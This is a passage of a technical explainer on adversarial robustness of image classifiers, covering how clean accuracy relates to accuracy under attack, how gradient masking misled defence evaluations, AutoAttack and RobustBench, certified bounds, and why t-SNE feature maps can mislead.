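Undefended models score close to zero under strong attacks at the usual perturbation budgets, so comparing robust accuracies requires defended models. *VanillaBench* covers 186 defended models in four settings, with clean and robust accuracies taken from RobustBench. For all but two of these models, it also gives the clean accuracy of an undefended network with the same or a closely related architecture. One of its datasets, CIFAR-100, resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

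| Setting | Defended models | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Mean loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

The losses in the last column are rough estimates. For 94 models the reference is a related architecture, because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points, based on ten models, and the other losses change by about half a point at most. Many defended models were also trained on extra or computer-generated images, and the ImageNet reference networks use older training recipes. Both differences probably make the losses look smaller than they would if the networks' training differed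 only in the defence.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. A figure caption in the paper gives a range of 27% to 64% for robust accuracy in this setting, but the underlying data contradict both limits. RobustBench now ranks this model second because a stronger attack reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%. The model is a modified version of the first-ranked network, which has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under attack.

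The CIFAR-10 ranking has no entries from after 2024, and stronger results exist elsewhere. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports an image transformer with 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is a percentage point higher than that of the undefended network RobustBench lists for comparison, but the transformer has a different architecture and was trained on far more images. On ImageNet, the top model in *VanillaBench* has 62.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, while *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% for a model with a billion parameters and a billion training images.

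### How well clean accuracy ranks defended models

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings of the same models agree. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* includes a table of 17 defended ImageNet models, all tested on the same 1,000 images at 4/255. The rank correlation between their clean accuracy and their accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.73, so the more accurate models tend to be more robust.

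Even so, clean accuracy is little help in choosing between similar models. Six of the 17 have clean accuracies within 1.3 points of each other:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 75.3 | 38.8 |
| XCiT-S12 | 74.5 | 43.1 |
| XCiT-M12 | 75.3 | 47.0 |
| Modified wide ResNet | 74.6 | 49.6 |
| XCiT-L12 | 75.8 | 49.6 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 75.0 | 53.6 |

The differences in clean accuracy among these six models could easily be due to chance, since there were only 1,000 test images, but their accuracy under attack varies by 14.8 points. The rank correlation between the two accuracies is 0.03.

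The correlation of 0.73 also doesn't show that raising clean accuracy makes a model more robust. Model size probably explains much of it. The table includes four sizes of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and both accuracies rise with size, from 73.4% clean and 50.1% under attack to 78.1% and 60.5%. Both also rise with size in the three XCiT transformers. The two accuracies don't always rise together across families, since the largest XCiT is 2.4 points more accurate on clean images than the smallest ConvNeXt but slightly less robust.

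Training also affects robustness. Three of the 17 models are the same transformer, Swin-B, trained differently. Their clean accuracies are 75.3%, 77.6% and 79.1%, and their accuracies under AutoAttack, in the same order, are 38.8%, 57.7% and 53.1%. Su and colleagues found that models in the same family had similar robustness, but none of their models was trained to resist attacks.

All 17 models in the table come from the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench, so none of them is a failed defence. RobustBench's full CIFAR-10 ranking includes some, and the rank correlation between clean and robust accuracy across its 98 defended models is only 0.53. The correlation is 0.77 among the 87 most robust models and about −0.35 among the other 11, but nobody could make this split before running the attacks, since it uses the robust accuracies themselves. One failed defence among the 11 has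 slightly higher clean accuracy than the top-ranked model (93.79% against 93.68%), but its accuracy under attack is 0.26%, compared with 73.71% for the top-ranked model.

Experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest why the correlation among working defences is positive. They varied the share of computer-generated images in the adversarial training of a smaller transformer. With none, it had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack. With 90%, it had 94.4% and 73.8%. Larger networks and longer training also raised both accuracies. A ranking that mixes models trained with more and fewer resources will therefore tend to show a positive correlation, even if every team has to give up some clean accuracy for robustness with the resources it has.

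More resources don't always improve both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, though. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) made an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network four times as wide without adding data. Clean accuracy rose from 78.4% to 85.4%, but accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.5% to 43.2%. On the training images, accuracy under attack rose from 50.4% to 90.3%, so the wider network was overfitting.

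### How the choice of models reverses the sign

Undefended models have high clean accuracy and almost no robustness, so adding them to a group of defended models lowers the correlation between clean and attacked accuracy. The CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench lists one undefended network, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% under attack. Including it lowers the rank correlation from 0.53 to 0.49. If the table had one such network for every defended model, the correlation would be about −0.73, even with the same defended models.

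This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within one group reverses when the data also include another group. The undefended group shows no relationship here, because its models all score 0% under attack and robust accuracy cannot rank them. Su and colleagues could rank their models only because they measured how large a change was needed to fool each one. Their negative slope and the positive correlations among defended models therefore also describe different quantities.

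Which correlation matters therefore depends on the decision. For a developer who doesn't know whether a CIFAR-10 model has any defence, unusually high clean accuracy is some evidence that it has none. Among models with working defences, higher clean accuracy is weak evidence of more robustness. In both cases, clean accuracy is a poor substitute for testing the model with attacks.

### The same pictures with different pixel values

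The relationship between clean and attacked accuracy also depends on the dataset, even when the architecture and training method stay the same. Ding and colleagues set out to explain why attacked accuracy differed so much between MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the best clean accuracies differed by less than three points. The adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy under attack on MNIST, about twice their figure for CIFAR-10, even though the attack budget was much larger on MNIST (0.3 versus 8/255).

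A reversible transformation of every image cannot change the best achievable clean accuracy, because a classifier can simply undo the transformation first. But the transformation can move images closer to the boundary between classes or farther from it, which changes how many of them an attacker can push across. Ding and colleagues give an example with inputs of $d$ values, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the label depends only on whether the first value exceeds ½. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can then flip only the inputs whose first value is within ε of ½, which is a share of 2ε. Now rearrange the inputs, one to one, so that the label depends on whether the sum of all the values exceeds $d/2$. The attacker can use every value at once, and the share of inputs that can be flipped is

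$$\text{robust error} \ge 1 - \frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

For inputs of CIFAR-10 size ($d = 3{,}072$) and ε = 8/255, the robust error rises from about 6% to at least 92%. The best classifier has 100% clean accuracy in both cases.

They then altered real datasets in ways that leave the pictures easy to recognize. On MNIST, they either rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 or smoothed the edges of the digits. On CIFAR-10, they varied the saturation level. Levels above 2 push colour values towards 0 or 1, level 2 changes nothing, and lower levels pull the values towards the middle. For each version, they trained one network normally and another adversarially, and tested both on that version. The PGD budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

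| Dataset version | Ordinary training, clean (%) | Adversarial training, clean (%) | Adversarial training, under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, most smoothed | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 1 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
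| CIFAR-10, saturation level 16 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |

Clean accuracy varies by about two points across these CIFAR-10 versions with ordinary training, while accuracy under attack ranges from 33.0% to 79.4% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks' clean accuracy doesn't rise with their robustness either. It is highest on the original images and several points lower on the saturated ones, where the networks are much more robust. Much higher saturation removes information from the images, and clean accuracy with ordinary training also drops, to 80.3% when every pixel value is 0 or 1.

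Saturation moves images of different classes farther apart, which makes a change of 8/255 small by comparison, but this can explain only part of its effect on accuracy under attack. Ding and colleagues shrank the pixel range of original and rounded MNIST until the typical distance between classes matched that of a smoothed version. Accuracy under attack still differed, at 91.3% for the smoothed images, 94.6% for the original ones and 98.6% for the rounded ones. To test whether pixel values near 0 or 1 leave the attacker less room, they also let the attack go outside the valid range. This lowered accuracy by two points on rounded MNIST and hardly at all on the other versions.

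The CIFAR-10 results come from a ten-step PGD attack, so a stronger attack might narrow the differences. For MNIST, Ding and colleagues provide evidence that doesn't depend on any attack. They used a training method that gives a mathematical guarantee, and their network's error under attack on rounded MNIST is provably at most 3.0%. On the original MNIST images, the same method could guarantee only an error of at most 37.7%.

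Changes common in everyday photography can have a similar effect. Brightening or darkening the CIFAR-10 images with gamma correction, a standard way to adjust exposure, barely changed clean accuracy, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied widely. A training method that does well on a robustness benchmark may therefore do much worse on pictures taken with different exposure settings, even after retraining on those pictures.

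## Defences whose measured robustness fell under stronger attacks

An attack can reveal weaknesses that clean accuracy misses, but it gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If 40% of test images have no harmful change within the budget, and an attack succeeds on only half of the other 60%, the measured robust accuracy is 70% instead of the true 40%. Nobody knows how large this gap is until someone finds a stronger attack, and for many published defences it turned out to be tens of percentage points.

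### How gradients can mislead an attack

PGD relies on the gradient of the loss to find harmful changes. In a network with gradient masking, harmful changes exist near an image but the gradient doesn't lead to them. The cause can be as simple as rounding. A network converts its class scores $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i$ that are proportional to $e^{z_i}$. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$ for the correct class $y$, and its gradient is

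$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose a network scores the correct class one point above the runner-up, and we multiply all its scores by 200. Its predictions don't change, so the same perturbations still fool it. But the runner-up's probability is now about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit floating point rounds to zero. The correct class then has a probability of exactly 1, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

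Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy had a gradient of zero for almost every input value. A version of PGD that used cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%. The same kind of attack reduced it to 41.16% when it used a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's output scores.

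### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. The papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers, who know the whole network and can compute its gradients, but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. Their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

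Athalye and colleagues distinguish three reasons why gradient-based attacks can fail against these defences. The first is that part of the defence's calculation has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy under attack of 80% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The new attack reduced this to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

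Randomness can also make a defence seem more robust than it is. One defence resized and padded each ImageNet picture at random, so a gradient computed for one random choice was a poor guide to attacking the next. Its accuracy was 32.8% under its developers' strongest attack, and they thought it was computationally impossible to attack over many more random choices. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices and reduced accuracy to 0%.

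The third cause is a long chain of calculations, in which gradients can shrink towards zero or become extremely large. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up each picture before classification, had a reported accuracy of 46% under attack on CIFAR-10. An attack using an approximate gradient reduced it to 9%.

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracies claimed for the two remaining defences, both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network was still 47% accurate under attack.

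Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks, which don't use the network's gradients, do better than white-box attacks.
- Random sampling finds harmful changes where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.

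The last sign is the easiest to interpret, because an attacker with no limit can replace the picture entirely. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one small network still had 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with an unlimited budget, so the attack was clearly failing. The absence of all five signs doesn't rule out obfuscation. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticizes treating the list as a sufficient test for this reason, and Athalye and colleagues had already warned that their list might be incomplete.

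### Four attacks with fixed settings

Croce and Hein thought that many evaluations failed for more ordinary reasons. Researchers often chose a poor step size for PGD, used cross-entropy where it gives no useful gradient, or ran only one kind of attack. AutoAttack addresses all three problems by combining four attacks:

- The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, each time restarting from the best point so far. Its loss is cross-entropy.
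- The second uses the same procedure with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, also with nine target classes.
- Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's output scores, so masked gradients can't mislead it directly.

In its basic form, the loss in the second attack is

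$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 200 multiplies the numerator and the denominator equally, so the loss doesn't change.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. For every model, the three gradient-based attacks use 100 steps per run and Square Attack uses 5,000 queries. Developers don't choose the step size, and therefore can't make a defence look more robust by choosing a bad one.

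The results for four CIFAR-10 networks show why Croce and Hein wanted a variety of attacks. The perturbation budget is about 8/255, and all figures are accuracies in percent.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
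| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Modified softmax loss | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

Three of the four attacks reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to nearly the same level, and Square Attack was weaker. On each of the other networks, at least one attack failed badly. For example, FAB caused no new errors on the k-winners-take-all network, while Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.44%.

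Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 models without randomness, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight of those. In the worst case, an MNIST network fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. For the one exception, AutoAttack gave an accuracy 0.03 points higher than the original paper, which had used an attack with 180 restarts that took much more computation. A version of AutoAttack for randomized defences also lowered all nine results it was used on, seven of them by more than 10 points.

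These corrections changed which defences looked best. Among the CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, the highest published accuracy under attack was 68.7%. AutoAttack reduced that network's accuracy to 36.45%, well below that of Mądry and colleagues' network, which fell only three points from its published figure.

### A standard test and tailored attacks

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around AutoAttack. They fix the dataset and budget and run the attack themselves instead of relying on developers' results. They exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models that use randomness, and models that run an optimization loop while classifying. They know of no standard test that works reliably on such models. These exclusions are close to the three causes that Athalye and colleagues identified.

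RobustBench's maintainers invite adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, even on models that meet these conditions. If AutoAttack were the only test, developers could adapt their defences to it, knowingly or not. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. It reduced the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy to 18.50%, but running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.40%. AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved. RobustBench lists both the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached.

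AutoAttack is still widely accepted, as *VanillaBench* notes, and it still finds adversarial examples that weaker attacks miss. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a network with 51.31% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

It is less clear how far AutoAttack itself can be trusted. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that masked gradients are unlikely to inflate its results, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. That argument is reasonable for ordinary networks, but Square Attack is a weak safeguard by itself. In the last row of the table, a network with no robustness kept 35.82% accuracy under Square Attack.

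Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a more recent defence, makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 with the developers' code and attacked 100 test images with perturbations of up to 8/255. Accuracy was 88.9% without an attack and 61.8% under AutoAttack. A plain PGD attack with 500 steps was stronger, reducing accuracy to 54.0%.

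They then replaced the rule for combining predictions with a simple average, attacked this easier network, and used the resulting images against the original. Accuracy fell to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over the defence's randomness lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. None of these techniques was new. RobustBench would have excluded this defence because of its randomness, so the case doesn't discredit RobustBench's ranking, but it shows that running AutoAttack alone isn't enough for a new kind of defence.

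Tailored attacks can also understate a defence's robustness. The first version of this evaluation did so because a bug allowed changes up to ten times the permitted size. An attack gives an upper bound on robustness only if its changes stay within the permitted size. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

An attack's strength also depends on its software implementation. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarize a comparison of 102 attacks on nine networks. They score each attack by how close it comes, across all budgets, to the best result any attack achieved. The self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss, so knowing which attack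 a paper used isn't enough to tell how strong it was.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Tailored attacks take expert work, and Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do it. Their best agent succeeded on 21% of real defences, but that result is from early 2025 and is little evidence of what current agents can do. *Auto-ART* (2026) presents a framework that automatically screens models for signs of masking, partly by comparing white-box and black-box results.

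### Proved lower bounds

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to an image alters the network's answer. The share of test images with both a correct answer and a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy. One method calculates how far the class scores could move under any permitted change. Another, randomized smoothing, combines the network's answers on many noisy copies of the image, often about 1,000, and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Attacks give an upper bound, and the two bounds can be close. For one MNIST network at a budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein cite a proved lower bound of 93.32%, and AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96%, which leaves only 0.64% of the test images undecided. No future attack within that budget can reduce accuracy below 93.32%. The original paper's attack had given 96.38%, which overstated the network's robustness by about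 three points. Such a narrow gap between the two bounds is unusual, especially for networks that weren't trained with certification in mind.

### Maps made with a weak attack

A t-SNE map of attacked images shows only the features of the altered images that the attack found. If the attack fails, those features usually stay near the features of the clean images, and the map looks like that of a robust network. In the extreme case of the network with vanishing gradients, an attack that follows a zero gradient doesn't change the image at all, so the attacked points would lie almost exactly on the clean ones.

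In *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) proposed a training method that pushes the features of different classes far apart. They included a reassuring two-dimensional plot of the penultimate layer, which shows an image before and after a PGD attack. With their defence, the attacked image stays in the region of its true class. They also checked for several signs of gradient masking and concluded that the defence didn't cause it.

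Their PGD attack took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Even so, their main result against it on CIFAR-10 was 46.7% accuracy at a budget of 0.03, so fewer than half of the test images had the outcome that the plot shows. Croce and Hein later tested a publicly available network with this defence and 89.16% clean accuracy. The self-adjusting PGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy to 8.16%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 0.28%. Because the label depends only on the penultimate features, AutoAttack must have moved those features out of the true class's region for nearly every image.

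Attacked points that land in another class's region of a t-SNE map are good evidence of a weakness if the attack stayed within its perturbation budget. Points that stay in place are weak evidence of robustness unless the attack was strong, so a reader needs to know which attack the map shows and how accurate the network was under AutoAttack or a tailored attack.

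## How t-SNE makes a map, and what cannot be read from it

A map of a network's features can mislead because no flat picture can preserve all the distances between points with hundreds of coordinates. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), which preserves near neighbours and gives up most of the long distances. Each step of the calculation discards some information about the data, which limits what a reader can infer from the map.

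### From distances to neighbour probabilities

The input is a list of $n$ points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, for example the penultimate-layer features of $n$ images. t-SNE centres a bell curve of width $\sigma_i$ on each point and turns the distances to the other points into probabilities:

$$g_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}, \qquad p_{j|i} = \frac{g_{ij}}{\sum_{k \ne i} g_{ik}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between $x_i$ and $x_j$, and $g_{ij}$ is the weight that the bell curve around point $i$ gives to point $j$. Van der Maaten and Hinton interpret $p_{j|i}$ as the chance that point $i$ would pick point $j$ as its neighbour.

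Suppose a point has only two neighbours, at squared distances 1 and 4, and the width is 1. Their weights are $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.607$ and $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, so the nearer one gets a probability of 0.607/0.742, or 0.82. With a width of 2 it would get only 0.59. Beyond a few widths the bell curve is practically zero, so if a point has close neighbours, it makes almost no difference whether some other point is ten widths away or a hundred.

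The user doesn't set the widths directly. Instead the user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that each point should have:

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

If $k$ neighbours are equally probable and the rest have probability zero, the perplexity is $k$. In the example it is 1.6 at a width of 1 and 1.97 at a width of 2. For each point, t-SNE searches for the width that gives the chosen perplexity, usually between 5 and 50. The curves are therefore narrow where points are dense and broad where they are sparse. This gives every point a similar number of neighbours but removes much of the difference between a tight cluster and a loose one.

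Point $i$ may have a high probability of picking $j$ while $j$ almost never picks $i$, so t-SNE averages the two directions:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

These values add up to 1 over all ordered pairs. A remote point may be an unlikely neighbour for every other point, but its own neighbour probabilities still sum to 1, so its values total at least $1/(2n)$. Van der Maaten and Hinton wanted this minimum because an outlier would otherwise have almost no influence on the objective, and its place on the map would be nearly arbitrary. The minimum also ties every outlier substantially to some other points, however far away they are.

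### Placing the points on the map

Each $x_i$ gets a position $y_i$ in the plane. t-SNE measures the similarity of two map positions with a different curve, Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \ne l} \left(1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2\right)^{-1}}$$

An earlier version of the method used a bell curve here too, and its maps were crowded. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, but doubling the radius of a circle in the plane multiplies its area by only four. A point can therefore have many more moderately distant neighbours in the data than the map can fit at the right distance. The t-distribution falls off more slowly, which lets these neighbours move outwards. A pair has half the weight of two coinciding points when it is 0.83 units apart under the old curve and 1 unit apart under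 the new one. It has a hundredth of the weight at about 2.1 and 10 units. The change therefore hardly moves close pairs but puts moderately dissimilar pairs more than four times as far apart. Some of the white space between clusters on a t-SNE map comes from using the t-distribution.

t-SNE looks for positions that make the map similarities $q_{ij}$ match the data similarities $p_{ij}$. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

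$$C = \sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

This measure penalises separating similar points more than it penalises placing dissimilar points together. If a pair has $p = 0.01$ but the map separates it so widely that $q = 0.0001$, the pair adds 0.046 to the objective. If the two values are swapped, so that the map places dissimilar points side by side, the pair adds −0.0005. This second error raises the objective only indirectly, because all the $q_{ij}$ must add up to 1 and a larger $q$ for this pair leaves less for the others.

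The positions start as a tiny random cloud, and gradient descent then moves them step by step. The gradient for one point is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4 \sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij}) \frac{y_i - y_j}{1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2}$$

Each pair acts like a spring, which pulls the two points together if they are more similar in the data than on the map and pushes them apart if they are less similar. At the start, t-SNE multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by a constant, which is called early exaggeration. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps, and a later standard implementation uses 12 for the first 250. Early exaggeration favours a clustered layout because the stronger attraction gathers neighbours into tight clumps, leaving empty space that lets whole clumps move past one another.

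On 6,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, t-SNE separated the ten classes almost perfectly without using their labels. A variant used all 60,000 images to compute the neighbour probabilities. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest point had an error rate of 5.13% using only the two coordinates of this variant's map, compared with 5.75% using all 784 pixels. The map therefore preserved most of the useful information about which digits are close to each other.

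### One map for strong and weak clusters

In the small example, add 100 to both squared distances. The neighbours are now at distances of 10.05 and 10.20, which differ by only 1.5%, whereas before one was twice as far away as the other. But the nearer one still gets a probability of 0.82, because the added amount cancels:

$$\frac{e^{-(1+100)/2}}{e^{-(1+100)/2} + e^{-(4+100)/2}} = \frac{e^{-50}\,e^{-1/2}}{e^{-50}\left(e^{-1/2} + e^{-2}\right)} = 0.82$$

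The same happens for any number of points. Since the probabilities don't change, the perplexity doesn't either, and the search picks the same widths. Multiplying all distances by a constant also leaves the $p_{ij}$ unchanged, because the widths scale by the same constant. t-SNE uses nothing about the data except the $p_{ij}$, so none of these changes can affect the map.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, drew several consequences from this invariance. They measure the strength of clusters mainly by the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

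$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the silhouette score of a dataset is the average over all points. It is 1 for perfectly separated clusters and about 0 when there is no separation. A point with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ scores 0.5. If these averages become 10.05 and 10.20, as the distances did in the example, the score falls to 0.015.

Bergam and colleagues proved that any clustered dataset has impostors. These are other datasets that have exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity, but whose silhouette scores can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's. Even a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1.

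A well-known dataset contains measurements on 2,638 single cells, with 50 values per cell. Squeezing all the squared distances between cells into a narrow band just above 1, then computing coordinates that have those distances, produces an impostor dataset. The t-SNE maps of the two datasets are hard to tell apart, although a table of the actual distances shows far weaker clusters in the impostor.

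The groups in this demonstration were not invented by t-SNE. They exist in both the real data and the impostor, because every cell has the same neighbours in the same order in each. The map conceals only how slight the differences in distance have become in the impostor. An exact impostor generally needs one dimension fewer than the number of points, which is 2,637 here instead of 50. A network with 512 features per image therefore could not produce an exact impostor for 10,000 images, but it might come close. Many users first reduce their data to a few dozen dimensions, which breaks the exact invariance. Bergam and colleagues tried this on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters and still got similar maps from data with very different silhouette scores.

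The white space between the cat and dog clusters therefore doesn't show how far an attacker must move an image's features to get from one to the other. Two networks could have similar maps even if the distance between classes, relative to the spread within them, is large in one and tiny in the other.

### Different maps of nearly identical data

Because of the same invariance, nearly identical datasets can produce very different maps. Bergam and colleagues proved that for any two maps t-SNE can produce with the same number of points, there are two datasets, one for each map, whose corresponding squared distances differ by less than 1%, or by any smaller margin one chooses. In the proof, they add a huge constant to all the squared distances in the datasets behind the two maps, then shrink both datasets to the same scale. All points in each dataset are then almost equally far apart, so the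 two datasets are nearly identical, but each still produces its original map. To illustrate this, they changed the distances between 200 equidistant points by at most about 1%, and different changes produced maps that looked completely different.

Two such datasets are nearly identical only relative to the total distances. t-SNE uses only the small differences that remain, and these can have a clear pattern. The result is therefore most worrying when all points are almost equally far apart, since measurement error could then be as large as the pattern. High-dimensional data often come close to this condition. A quick test is to compare the largest distance between two points with the smallest.

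The same data can also give different maps, because the starting positions are random and the objective has many local minima. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, ran a standard implementation on points along a straight line in three dimensions. The random start left the line tangled, and later steps could not untangle it. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, argue that this is a general property of the objective. For data that are symmetric around a centre, they construct infinitely many different layouts with zero gradient, some with clusters that the data don't have. Their main theorem depends on two conjectures, and gradient descent would not necessarily settle at a layout with zero gradient. Van der Maaten and Hinton acknowledged that maps can differ between runs, but they found little variation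 in quality.

### One added point

Adding a single point to a dataset can erase clearly visible clusters from its t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the others, the two clusters disappeared from the map. The same happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

This happens because, in high-dimensional space, almost all points in a cluster are closer to its centre than to each other. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, the squared distance is about 4,000 between two points in the same cluster, but only about 2,000 between a point and the cluster's centre. When the clusters are not too far apart, a point added at the mean of the whole dataset is therefore closer to almost every point than any other point is. If the perplexity is 30 and a point's other 399 neighbours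 are about equally far away, the added point gets about 55% of the probability, so most points end up tied mainly to it. t-SNE also has to widen the bell curve to reach a perplexity of 30, which reduces the effect of the small difference in distance between members of the same cluster and members of the other one.

Bergam and colleagues proved an extreme case of this for a perplexity of 1. They took one dataset with no clusters and another with two clusters and a silhouette score of 0.42, and showed that adding one suitable point to each gives them exactly the same possible maps.

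Such a point would not occur by accident in a set of ordinary images, but attacked images are also added points, and their features can land between the clusters of the clean ones. If the clean clusters look blurred on a joint map of clean and attacked images, the added points may have changed the layout even though the clean features have not changed.

### Outliers that the map pulls in

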